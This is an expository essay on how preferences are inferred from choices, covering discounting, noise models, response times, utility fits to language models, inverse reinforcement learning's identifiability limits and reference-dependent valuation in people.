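If $50 now is as good as $100 in a year, the agent values money a year away at half its face value. An exponential curve halves the value for each year of delay. A hyperbolic curve divides the face value by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in years and k is 1 in this case. The two curves agree at one year, but at two years the $100 is worth $25 on the exponential curve and about $33 on the hyperbolic one.

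If an exponential and a hyperbolic discounter are both indifferent between $50 now and $100 in one year, a choice between $29 now and $100 in two years would distinguish them, since only the exponential discounter would take the $29. Delaying both original payments by a year would also distinguish them. The exponential discounter would still be indifferent between $50 in one year and $100 in two, but the hyperbolic discounter would now value them at $25 and $33 and prefer the $100.

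Utility curvature affects the estimate too. If the agent has square-root utility, indifference between $50 now and $100 in a year implies that it multiplies next year's utility by 0.71, not 0.5. An analyst who assumes linear utility would mistake part of the curvature for impatience. Risky choices can measure the curvature separately, provided the same utility function applies to risk and to delay. (Sequential decisions, where one choice changes the later options, bring further confounds.)

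### Where the noise enters

*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) showed that standard random utility models of risk and time preferences can sharply violate our expectations about choice, for example that a more risk-averse agent will take a gamble less often.

Consider $25 for certain against equal chances of $64 and $4. A common utility formula is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with ln x in its place when γ is 1, and a higher γ means more risk aversion. With σ set at 5, the logit model predicts:

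| Risk aversion γ | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 48% |

Above some level of γ, the formula makes all the utilities so small that the gap between the options shrinks. The noise stays the same size, so the predicted probability of choosing either option approaches 50%. An agent that takes the gamble 39% of the time could therefore have a γ of about 0.53 or of 2, which are very different attitudes to risk. Apesteguia and Ballester warn that such models may have identification problems and give biased estimates.

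One remedy is to put the noise in γ itself. The agent draws a value of γ on each occasion and then chooses without error, so it takes this gamble whenever the draw is below 0.5. Raising the typical γ always makes the agent less likely to take the gamble. But under this model the agent never chooses an option that is worse at every γ, such as $20 instead of $25, so a single mistaken choice of that kind would rule the model out. Analysts usually have to add a small chance of random error.

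Even the inferred direction of a preference can depend on assumptions about noise. Suppose an agent chooses x over y 60% of the time. The logit model implies that x has the higher utility, because the model's noise is symmetric. But x's utility might exceed y's by 1 on 60% of occasions and fall below it by 3 on the other 40%. Then y's average utility is higher by 0.6, although the agent usually chooses x. Choice frequencies can't rule this out without some assumption about the noise.

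### What response times add

In 2021, the economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer showed how response times can replace that assumption. Their approach assumes that people decide faster when the momentary difference in utility is larger. In the example, the agent would choose y quickly and x slowly, so an observer who timed the choices would see more y than x among the fastest ones and would not conclude that x was better.

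Their condition for inferring a preference for x is that, at every time t,

P(x) × F_x(t) ≥ P(y) × F_y(t)

Here F_x(t) is the share of x choices made by time t, so the left side is the share of all occasions that have ended in x by then. Fast responses correspond to large utility differences. If x's share is never the smaller one, then differences of at least any given size favour x at least as often as they go against it. The average difference therefore can't be negative, whatever the shape of the noise. Using response times replaces one assumption with another, though, and a person may also answer slowly because she is tired or has trouble reading the question.

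Response times can provide a separate estimate of utility parameters, because people tend to choose more slowly when they are nearly indifferent. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting a gamble with equal chances of winning $20 and losing $10. If a person's slowest choices cluster around such gambles, her loss aversion is probably about 2.

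One group of researchers tested this idea with choices about risk, delay and sharing money. They averaged the parameter values that would have made each person indifferent on the slowest tenth of trials. They also fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which a noisy signal drifts towards one option at a speed proportional to the utility difference, until it reaches a threshold. For this fit they used only the response times. The table gives the correlations, across people, with estimates from the choices themselves:

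| Parameter | Slowest tenth of trials | Drift-diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Discount rate | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Dislike of having less than the other person | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Dislike of having more than the other person | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The drift-diffusion estimates also matched between 76% and 80% of the actual choices, but they beat a simpler benchmark in only two of the four cases. The benchmark is a single parameter, the average of the indifference values over all the questions. It already predicts many choices because experimenters usually pick questions on which they expect the average person to be close to indifferent. The correlations are better evidence that response times carry information about the individual, but they are too low for response times to replace choices.

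### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted random utility models to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. To save queries, they concentrated on pairs with similar fitted utilities and few previous comparisons.

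Their model gives each event x a normally distributed utility with mean μ_x and variance s_x², so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(s_x² + s_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As in the logit model, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the choices unchanged.

Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive each model was, how often its choices among three events formed a cycle, and how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. All three improved as models became larger or more capable. Cycles fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for an agent choosing at random. The largest models' utilities for lotteries were closer to the average utility of the possible results. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

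The researchers also tested discounting over delays of 1 to 60 months, long enough to separate the two curves. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential fitted them poorly. They excluded models without a consistent curve from the main analysis. They concluded from the hyperbolic shape that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but that weight also depends on k. A hyperbola with a k of 1 per month reduces $1,000 in five years to about $16, while an exponential that loses 1% a month leaves $547.

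Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve to the model's choices for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives, and calculated the ratio from the numbers of lives that had equal utility. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of utility, but it depends heavily on a. Suppose a is the same for both countries and the variances of the two utilities add up to 1. A ten-to-one ratio then means that the model chooses the Japanese lives in 88% of comparisons between equal numbers of lives if a is 0.5, but in only 59% if a is 0.1. If a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, it can therefore have an extreme exchange rate with only a slight preference for one country.

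Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, objected that the questions forced GPT-4o to favour someone. They had it compare the same countries on rating scales with and without a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o favoured some countries on the scale without a midpoint, but answered "No preference" every time the midpoint was available. The study averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so it is not an exact replication. The neutral answers don't prove that the lean is an artefact, because an indifferent agent should split its forced choices evenly once the order of the options is balanced. They do suggest that the lean is too weak, or too unacceptable to state, to appear when a neutral answer is available.

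The order of the options can also affect the answer. Given $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever came first, though it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such order effects as expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders improved predictions of held-out choices. But a strong position bias can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model prefers x by 0.5 in log odds, and listing an option first adds 3 to its log odds. The model then picks x 97% of the time when it comes first and 8% when it comes second. The average is 52%, but without the bias the model would pick x 62% of the time. Averaging the log odds (3.5 and −2.5) instead of the percentages recovers the preference of 0.5.

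Prompt wording matters much more in some tests than in others. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version correlated strongly across seven languages and several phrasings. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money models would accept on a user's behalf in return for an inconvenience, and reports that switching from English usually raised the amount, sometimes a hundredfold. The tasks differ, but the results are also compatible in principle, because a correlation ignores any shift that affects all the utilities equally. A stable ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that the amount a model accepts will stay the same across languages.

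Prices can also be inconsistent with each other. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should need to be paid $10 to swap the first for the second. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran checks like this on language models' estimates of what a person would pay, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this result doesn't directly contradict the fits to models' own choices.

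The basic fit has since held up on seven newer models, which Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* using outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. Some of this accuracy may be easy to achieve, because many outcomes gave a number of lives saved and a model could prefer the larger number. But accuracy was still 92.1% for policy proposals, where that shortcut was not available.

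Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the sponsor would fund a stated outcome if their entry won. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the outcome. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of decided comparisons with entries for a low-ranked one, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

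Outcomes seem to affect the writing in some cases. When Zhou and Ackerman tied winning to a plainly harmful cause, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no stated cause. They also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

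## Preferences that no amount of choice data can tell apart

Many choices change what an agent can do later. A bus company that keeps an old engine saves money this month but may face a breakdown next month. The company may keep the engine because it dislikes paying for a new one, or because it expects the old one to last.

Economists and computer scientists both model such problems as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as an engine's mileage, and takes an action a, such as keeping or replacing the engine. It gets a reward r(s, a), which measures how much it likes taking that action in that state, and then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a unit of reward in the next period is worth now. The value of an action is

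Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of reaching s′ and choosing from there on. With logit noise, and with utility measured in units of that noise, P(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s, follows the earlier logit formula with Q in place of v. The value of a state is

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over the available actions b.

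Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function r from choices, and econometricians call their version dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields started separately and arrived at very similar equations. To explain noise in the choices, economists assume that the agent responds to influences the analyst can't see, while computer scientists often assume that it gets a bonus for varying its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that both assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities, so a record of states and actions isn't enough to tell which is right.

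Researchers in both fields want to know the reward because it might predict behaviour under conditions nobody has observed. Denmark's tax on new cars, for example, had varied too little for economists to see what a cut would do. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and calculated how they would respond to other rates. Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

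### Paying now for a later reward

Suppose an agent can pay 1 now to receive 3 in the next period, or do nothing. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, paying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, and the logit rule implies that this patient agent pays about 85% of the time. An agent that has no interest in the next period but values the act of paying at 1.7 would also pay about 85% of the time, so watching the two agents for longer would not help to tell them apart.

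Now suppose someone cancels the later payoff and both agents know it. Paying is then worth −1 to the patient agent, so it pays only 27% of the time. The short-sighted agent keeps paying as often as before. An analyst who had inferred the wrong reward would have fitted the old choices perfectly but predicted the new ones badly.

Ng, Harada and Russell described the general pattern in 1999 under the name of reward shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

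r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, let Φ be 3 in the state where the agent is about to collect its payoff and 0 everywhere else. The reward for paying rises from −1 to 1.7, and the reward for collecting falls from 3 to 0.

The change has no effect on behaviour because the added terms cancel. Over a sequence of states s0, s1, s2 and so on, they add up to

γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0) + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … = −Φ(s0)

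Only the potential of the starting state remains. It is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it can't influence the choice.

The formula includes s′, the state that the action leads to. If the agent's reward depended on s′ in this way, the reward for paying would fall back to −1 when paying no longer led to a payoff. The short-sighted agent likes paying whatever follows, so its reward would stay at 1.7. Both kinds of reward fit the original choices.

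When the analyst already knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity, because two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a potential in this way. Kang gives this theorem, which Magnac and Thesmar proved for economic models in 2002 and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stated for reinforcement learning in 2021. With ten engine mileages and two actions, for example, there are 20 reward values to find but only ten independent choice probabilities. The difference of ten matches the number of potentials, one for each mileage.

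*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the logarithm of the choice probability is always a reward that fits the observed choices. In the example, the more exact probabilities are 0.846 for paying and 0.154 for doing nothing. Their logarithms, about −0.17 and −1.87, again differ by 1.7. Under this reward, every future state has a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to look ahead.

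Any agent that takes every available action at least occasionally therefore fits a model in which it is completely short-sighted. No record of such an agent's choices can contradict the model the way a cycle of purchases contradicts GARP. A perfect fit is no evidence for the model, because a suitable reward exists even when the choices come from a quite different process, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out.

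### Beliefs and patience

Up to this point the analyst knew how patient the agent was and what it expected to happen. Without that knowledge, many more combinations fit. Each of these agents loses 1 by paying, and each pays 85% of the time:

| Agent | Worth of the later payoff | Discount factor | Believed chance of getting it | Value of paying | Value if the payoff comes at once | Value if the agent becomes certain of it |
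|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 3 | 0.9 | 100% | 1.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Impatient | 6 | 0.45 | 100% | 1.7 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Doubtful | 6 | 0.9 | 50% | 1.7 | 2 | 4.4 |

The original choices depend only on the product of the last payoff's worth, the discount factor and the agent's believed chance of receiving the payoff. Cancelling the payoff wouldn't separate these agents either, because paying would then be worth −1 to all of them. The experimenter would have to make the payoff arrive earlier to pick out the impatient agent, or guarantee it to pick out the doubtful one.

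In the example with ten mileages, the unknowns now include 180 transition probabilities and a discount factor as well as the 20 rewards. The analyst would have to work out 201 numbers from ten.

Economists usually reduce the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual frequencies of events. They can then estimate the transition probabilities from the data. They also often fix the discount factor in advance, although Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that choices can determine it under rational expectations and certain restrictions on the reward. Some machine-learning methods never estimate the transition probabilities, but Rawat and Rust explain that these methods still assume rational expectations, because they use the observed transitions in place of those the agent expected.

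When the reward is known, an analyst can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could estimate how servers thought the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. They attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. The assumed reward is plausible for a professional, but the conclusion depends on it, because a player who liked serving wide would appear to overestimate how often wide serves win.

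### The same behaviour from opposite rewards

The ambiguity gets much worse if the analyst also drops the assumption that all these agents try to get what they want, apart from some noise. Herrnstein and Heyman's pigeons earned about 60 fewer reinforcers an hour than they could have. They may have wanted only food and pursued it badly, or they may have wanted something else as well and pursued both successfully.

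Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate an agent into a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. This means p(R) = π, where π is the complete rule for what the agent does in each state. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who already knows π and the environment exactly can work out R.

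For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. If nothing else, there is the planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is. Suppose, to keep things simple, that an agent always pays 1 now for 3 later. These pairs all fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best action | −1 for paying, 3 for collecting |
| Chooses the worst action | 1 for paying, −3 for collecting |
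| Always pays, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Chooses whatever is best at the moment | 1 for paying, 0 for everything else |

Cancelling the payoff exposed the short-sighted agent, but it can't expose the agent that chooses the worst action. Without the later loss of 3, paying would gain that agent 1, so it would stop paying, as the rational agent does. Testing in more environments doesn't help, because reversing the signs of both planner and reward leaves behaviour unchanged in all of them. The same happens in the logit model if v and σ both change sign, but analysts don't notice because they assume σ is positive.

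Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that simplicity doesn't select the right pair:

1. Any pair that fits contains all the information in the behaviour, since running the planner on the reward reproduces it. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
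2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more lines are enough to build the planner that ignores an empty reward, or the reward for doing whatever the agent does. These pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also takes very little code. A sensible account of the agent and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. The sensible account is probably more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify where and how far the agent falls short of its aims.

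Armstrong and Mindermann support the last step with research on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to include the size of each such effect.

The argument counts any function from rewards to behaviour as a planner, however strange. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann prove formal versions of the middle two steps, but the last remains a conjecture, which they support with qualitative evidence. Even if the conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite.

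Armstrong and Mindermann care about this because a machine might have to infer what people want before acting for them. They apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss would be at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

### Where people get their assumptions

An obvious objection is that people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, which would be odd if the problem were insoluble. Jern, Lucas and Kemp found in 2017 that people's judgements of what others prefer were close to those of a model that works backwards from choices to preferences.

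Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. This seems right within limits. A person can use her own mind as a model of someone else's and so rule out the idea that the other person is trying to fail, but her mind is a less reliable guide to a pigeon or a language model.

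People's agreement about how to interpret behaviour also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about risk was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Two observers could therefore agree on everything a person does and still disagree about which of her choices were mistakes.

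A model can include such assumptions by specifying which biases the agent might have. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting and planning only a few steps ahead. Suppose a woman sets out for a café two periods away and passes a doughnut shop after one. A meal at the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 6, and she divides the value of anything t periods away by 1 + t. At home, she values the café at 3.3 and the doughnut at 3, so she heads for the café. At the shop, she values the doughnut at 6 and the café at only 5, so she stops for a doughnut.

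An analyst who assumes consistent discounting would conclude that she wanted the doughnut all along, while one who allows for hyperbolic discounting can conclude that she values the café more and gave in to temptation. But allowing for bias helps only if the model includes the bias she actually has.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn the biases from data by training a neural network to act as the planner, so they didn't have to specify a bias in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an earlier version of this work, note that the planner starts out close to noisily rational and then adapts to the agent's behaviour. That starting point is an assumption, and it keeps the planner away from the absurd solutions. Learning the planner could be better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation lost more accuracy than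 the learning gained.

### How far a small error can spread

Inferring a reward requires some assumption about the planner, so it matters how much a small error in that assumption distorts the result. An error in the assumed noise level is fairly harmless when the whole reward is unknown, because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

An error in the discount factor can be much more serious. Suppose an agent can accept a one-time cost now for a benefit of 1 in every later period. It accepts 85% of the time, which implies that the whole deal is worth 1.7. If its discount factor is 0.99, the benefits are worth 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the cost must be 97.3. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 would value the benefits at only 19 and infer a cost of 17.3. The analyst would underestimate the cost by more than 80%, yet the model would still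 fit the choices perfectly.

In a 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate studied this kind of problem in general, working out how far an agent's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit. They concluded that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. Some mistakes do much less damage, but an analyst who sees only a good fit cannot tell which kind the model contains.

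An agent's systematic mistakes mislead the analyst more than occasional random ones, which only make the choices look slightly noisy. Someone who takes the same wrong turning every day will look as if she likes that road, and each new day of data will make the analyst more confident that she does.

### Fixing part of the reward

Economists usually settle on one reward by assuming that they know the payoff of one action in every state. This is called an anchor action. In Rust's 1987 study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost Kang treats as part of the model's specification. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of 0, the value of each state satisfies

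V(s) = γ Σ p(s′|s, a₀) V(s′) − ln P(a₀|s)

The analyst can solve this equation for V, because everything else in it is known or observable. The value of any action is then Q(s, a) = V(s) + ln P(a|s), and subtracting the discounted value of what follows gives the action's reward.

In the payment example, the inferred preferences depend heavily on the anchor. The agent has only one possible action when it is about to collect the payoff, so the analyst has to supply the reward for collecting. If the analyst sets it to 0 by convention, the method gives a reward of 1.7 for paying, and the agent appears short-sighted. If the analyst sets it to 3, the method gives a reward of −1 for paying, and the agent appears patient.

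Kang calls the anchor a normalization because it doesn't limit which choices the model can explain. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". These descriptions don't really contradict each other, because a wrong anchor doesn't change how well the model fits existing choices but may ruin a forecast for changed conditions. To say what the agent values, a researcher needs a reason for the anchor that doesn't come from the choices.

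There is sometimes a decent reason to fix the reward of one option in advance. Lee, Sudhir and Wang studied readers of serialized fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of 0 from then on, which allowed them to separate enjoyment of an episode from anticipation of later ones. This assumption may not hold for every reader, because an evening without the next episode may be worth more to some than to others.

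The analyst can also fix an average reward instead of the reward for a single action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using historical outcome data in medicine, where the average reward under standard care could serve as the reference point.

Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to try to learn the real reward separately from shaping. In their method, a network learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's. Its score is the sum of a reward term, g(s), and a shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s), in the hope that g will capture the real reward. They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot. When they disabled two of its legs, a program trained only to imitate failed completely, but one trained on the learned reward developed a new way of crawling.

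That is impressive evidence that a learned reward can sometimes survive a change in the body or the world. According to Kang, though, the theoretical guarantee requires four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, each action's outcome is deterministic, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact solution. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. An agent that enjoys the act of paying violates the first condition, because its reward depends on the action as well as the state.

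### More than one environment

Observing the same agent under different conditions can replace some of these assumptions. Let c be the reward for paying and w the worth of the later payoff. The original choices imply that c + 0.9w = 1.7. Suppose the experimenter then makes the payoff arrive only half the time, and the agent, knowing this, pays 59% of the time. The value of paying is now about 0.35, so c + 0.45w = 0.35. The two equations give w = 3 and c = −1, which rules out the short-sighted agent.

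Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general version of this result. According to Rawat and Rust, they showed that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ enough. When the difference is small, the estimate is very sensitive to measurement error. If the payoff still arrived 95% of the time in the second environment, the value of paying would fall only to 1.565, and an error of 0.1 in measuring that value could change the estimate of w from 3 to 5.2 or to 0.8. With a 50% chance of the payoff, the same error would change the estimate by only about 0.2.

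The method assumes that the agent has the same reward in both environments and understands how they differ. It also assumes a planner, meaning a way the agent turns its reward into choices, because an agent that wanted the opposite and always failed to get it would satisfy both equations with the signs reversed.

### Predictions that don't need the reward

An analyst doesn't always have to know which of the possible rewards is correct. Van der Laan and colleagues show that all of them give the same difference in value between any two policies (rules for choosing actions), as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so the change cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's. In the payment example, always paying is worth 1.7 more than never paying, both for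 the patient agent and for the one that enjoys the act.

By the same reasoning, an analyst can forecast some behaviour without knowing the true reward. Van der Laan and colleagues give the examples of removing an option from an online platform and restricting the treatments a doctor can choose. The analyst can use the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as the reward, remove the option and solve the model again. The forecast is the same as with the true reward, provided the agent follows the assumed logit model and the remaining actions lead where they did before.

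An analyst with good data on the bus company could therefore predict what it would do if a regulator banned engine replacements below a certain mileage. It is harder to predict what the company would do if new engines wore out twice as fast, because faster wear changes the consequences of its actions. Reward functions that fit its past choices equally well could then give different forecasts.

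## When the agent's reference frame changes

Faster engine wear changes the outcomes of the bus company's actions. A fitted preference can also fail when every payoff stays the same, because the agent evaluates options relative to a reference frame that can change. Even if the agent's tastes stay fixed, this frame can shift in at least four ways: through changes in the baseline that separates gains from losses, the other options on offer, what the agent has learned so far, and the wording or layout of the choice.

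### The baseline for gains and losses

An employee who gets a $500 bonus may be pleased if she expected nothing and disappointed if she expected $1,000. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979), people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they expected, and losses weigh more than equal gains. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* describes the theory's value curve as S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses. Probability weighting aside, this shape makes people avoid risk among gains and accept it among losses.

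Loss aversion alone can mislead an analyst. Suppose a woman counts each dollar lost twice and each dollar gained once, and is otherwise neutral about risk. She chooses between $50 for certain and a half chance of a prize (otherwise nothing). The analyst raises the prize until she is indifferent, then fits the utility function x^r on the assumption that she measures everything from zero:

| Her baseline | How she sees the certain $50 | Prize that makes her indifferent | Fitted r |
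|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | A gain of $50 | $100 | 1 |
| $50 | No change | $150 | 0.63 |
| $200 | A loss of $150 | $100 | 1 |

Once she expects $50, getting nothing is a $50 loss that counts double, so the prize has to be $100 above her baseline to make up for it. The analyst would report that she had become much more averse to risk. If she later came to expect $200, the analyst would report that she had recovered, even though her tastes were the same throughout.

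To check for this, the analyst can change the starting point while keeping the final amounts the same. One group chooses between $50 and a 50% chance of $120. Another group gets $50 in advance and can keep it or take a bet with equal chances of winning $70 and losing $50. Both groups can end up with $50, $120 or nothing, so people who care only about final amounts should choose the same way in either group. The woman in the example would take the gamble in the first group and refuse it in the second, provided she had come to think of the $50 as hers.

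Even the weight on losses may not be constant. According to *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, it depends on the ranges of gains and losses on offer. Suppose an agent judges each gain as a share of the largest possible gain, and each loss as a share of the largest possible loss. If the gambles offer gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, a dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained. If both ranges end at $20, the two count equally. The experimenter's choice of gambles would then determine the agent's measured loss aversion.

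### Options learned in a rich pair and a poor pair

Stefano Palminteri, Sophie Bavard and their colleagues have studied what happens when people learn about options in one set and later encounter them in another. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues had 60 people learn about eight abstract symbols by trial and error. During learning, the symbols always appeared in the same four pairs. A choice from one pair could win €1 or nothing, and a choice from another could win 10 cents or nothing. The other two pairs involved losses of the same amounts. In each pair, one symbol gave the better result 75% of the time and the other 25%. The subjects then chose between the symbols in all 28 possible pairs, without feedback.

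The better symbol of the 10-cent pair earned 7.5 cents per choice on average, and the worse symbol of the €1 pair earned 25 cents. But the subjects chose the 7.5-cent symbol in 71% of all the choices that included it, and the 25-cent symbol in only 41%. Bavard and colleagues confirmed that subjects also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two.

One explanation is range normalization. The learner records each outcome x by its position between the lowest and highest outcomes in that pair:

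(x − min)/(max − min)

The learner rescales both a €1 win in the rich pair and a 10-cent win in the poor pair to 1, and winning nothing to 0. The worse symbol in the rich pair wins a quarter of the time, so its average value is 0.25, while the better symbol in the poor pair has an average value of 0.75. These values reflect how often each symbol wins, but not how much it pays.

Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, ran a similar experiment with 561 people in 11 countries. The rich pairs paid 10 points or nothing, and the poor pairs paid 1 point or nothing, again with chances of 75% and 25%. Later the same people chose between the same lotteries with the prizes and chances written out:

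| Average points of the two options | Range-normalized values | Chose the higher-paying option after learning | Chose it from descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 70% | 90% |
| 7.5 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 56% | 90% |
| 2.5 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 33% | 60% |

Risk aversion can't explain why people chose a 25% chance of 10 points over a 75% chance of 1 point only 33% of the time after learning, because most people chose the riskier option when they could read what it paid. A logit model fitted to the pooled choices would put the riskier option 0.7 units of utility below the safer one after learning, but 0.4 above it when people read descriptions. This difference could not be predicted from performance during learning, when people chose the better symbol about 80% of the time in both kinds of pair. The preference for the lower-paying option appeared in every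 country, whereas attitudes to the described risks differed between countries.

The same rescaling can make avoiding a loss look like a win. If the symbols in a pair can only lose 1 or nothing, losing nothing is the best outcome and has a normalized value of 1. In an experiment from *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, people chose between the better symbols of such pairs and the worse symbols of winning pairs. The former lost 0.1 or 0.2 per choice on average, and the latter gained 0.1 or 0.2. People chose the symbol with the average gain only 40% of the time.

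People only partly rescale rewards, though. In the 2018 experiments they learned somewhat better with €1 at stake than with 10 cents, which full rescaling would not predict. The model that fitted best overall gave weight ω to the rescaled reward and 1 − ω to the actual one. With rewards in euros, this model values the better 10-cent symbol above the worse €1 symbol once ω exceeds about 0.26, so a modest amount of rescaling can reverse the ranking.

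Many neuroscientists favour a different rule, divisive normalization, in which the learner divides each reward by the sum of the rewards on offer. The strict matching law has the same form. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, separated the two rules by changing the number of options. When an option worth 50 points appears with one worth 14, the range rule gives the 50-point option a value of 1, and adding a third option worth 32 doesn't change that value. Under the divisive rule, the third option lowers the 50-point option's value from 0.78 to 0.52.

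Eight experiments with 500 people in total gave evidence against the divisive rule. In the first, people chose the best options from sets of three at least as often as the best options from pairs. They also chose a 50-point option less often if they had learned about it alongside options worth 14 and 86 than if it had been the best in its set. The simple range rule also needed a correction, because people chose options from the middle of a range hardly more often than the worst ones.

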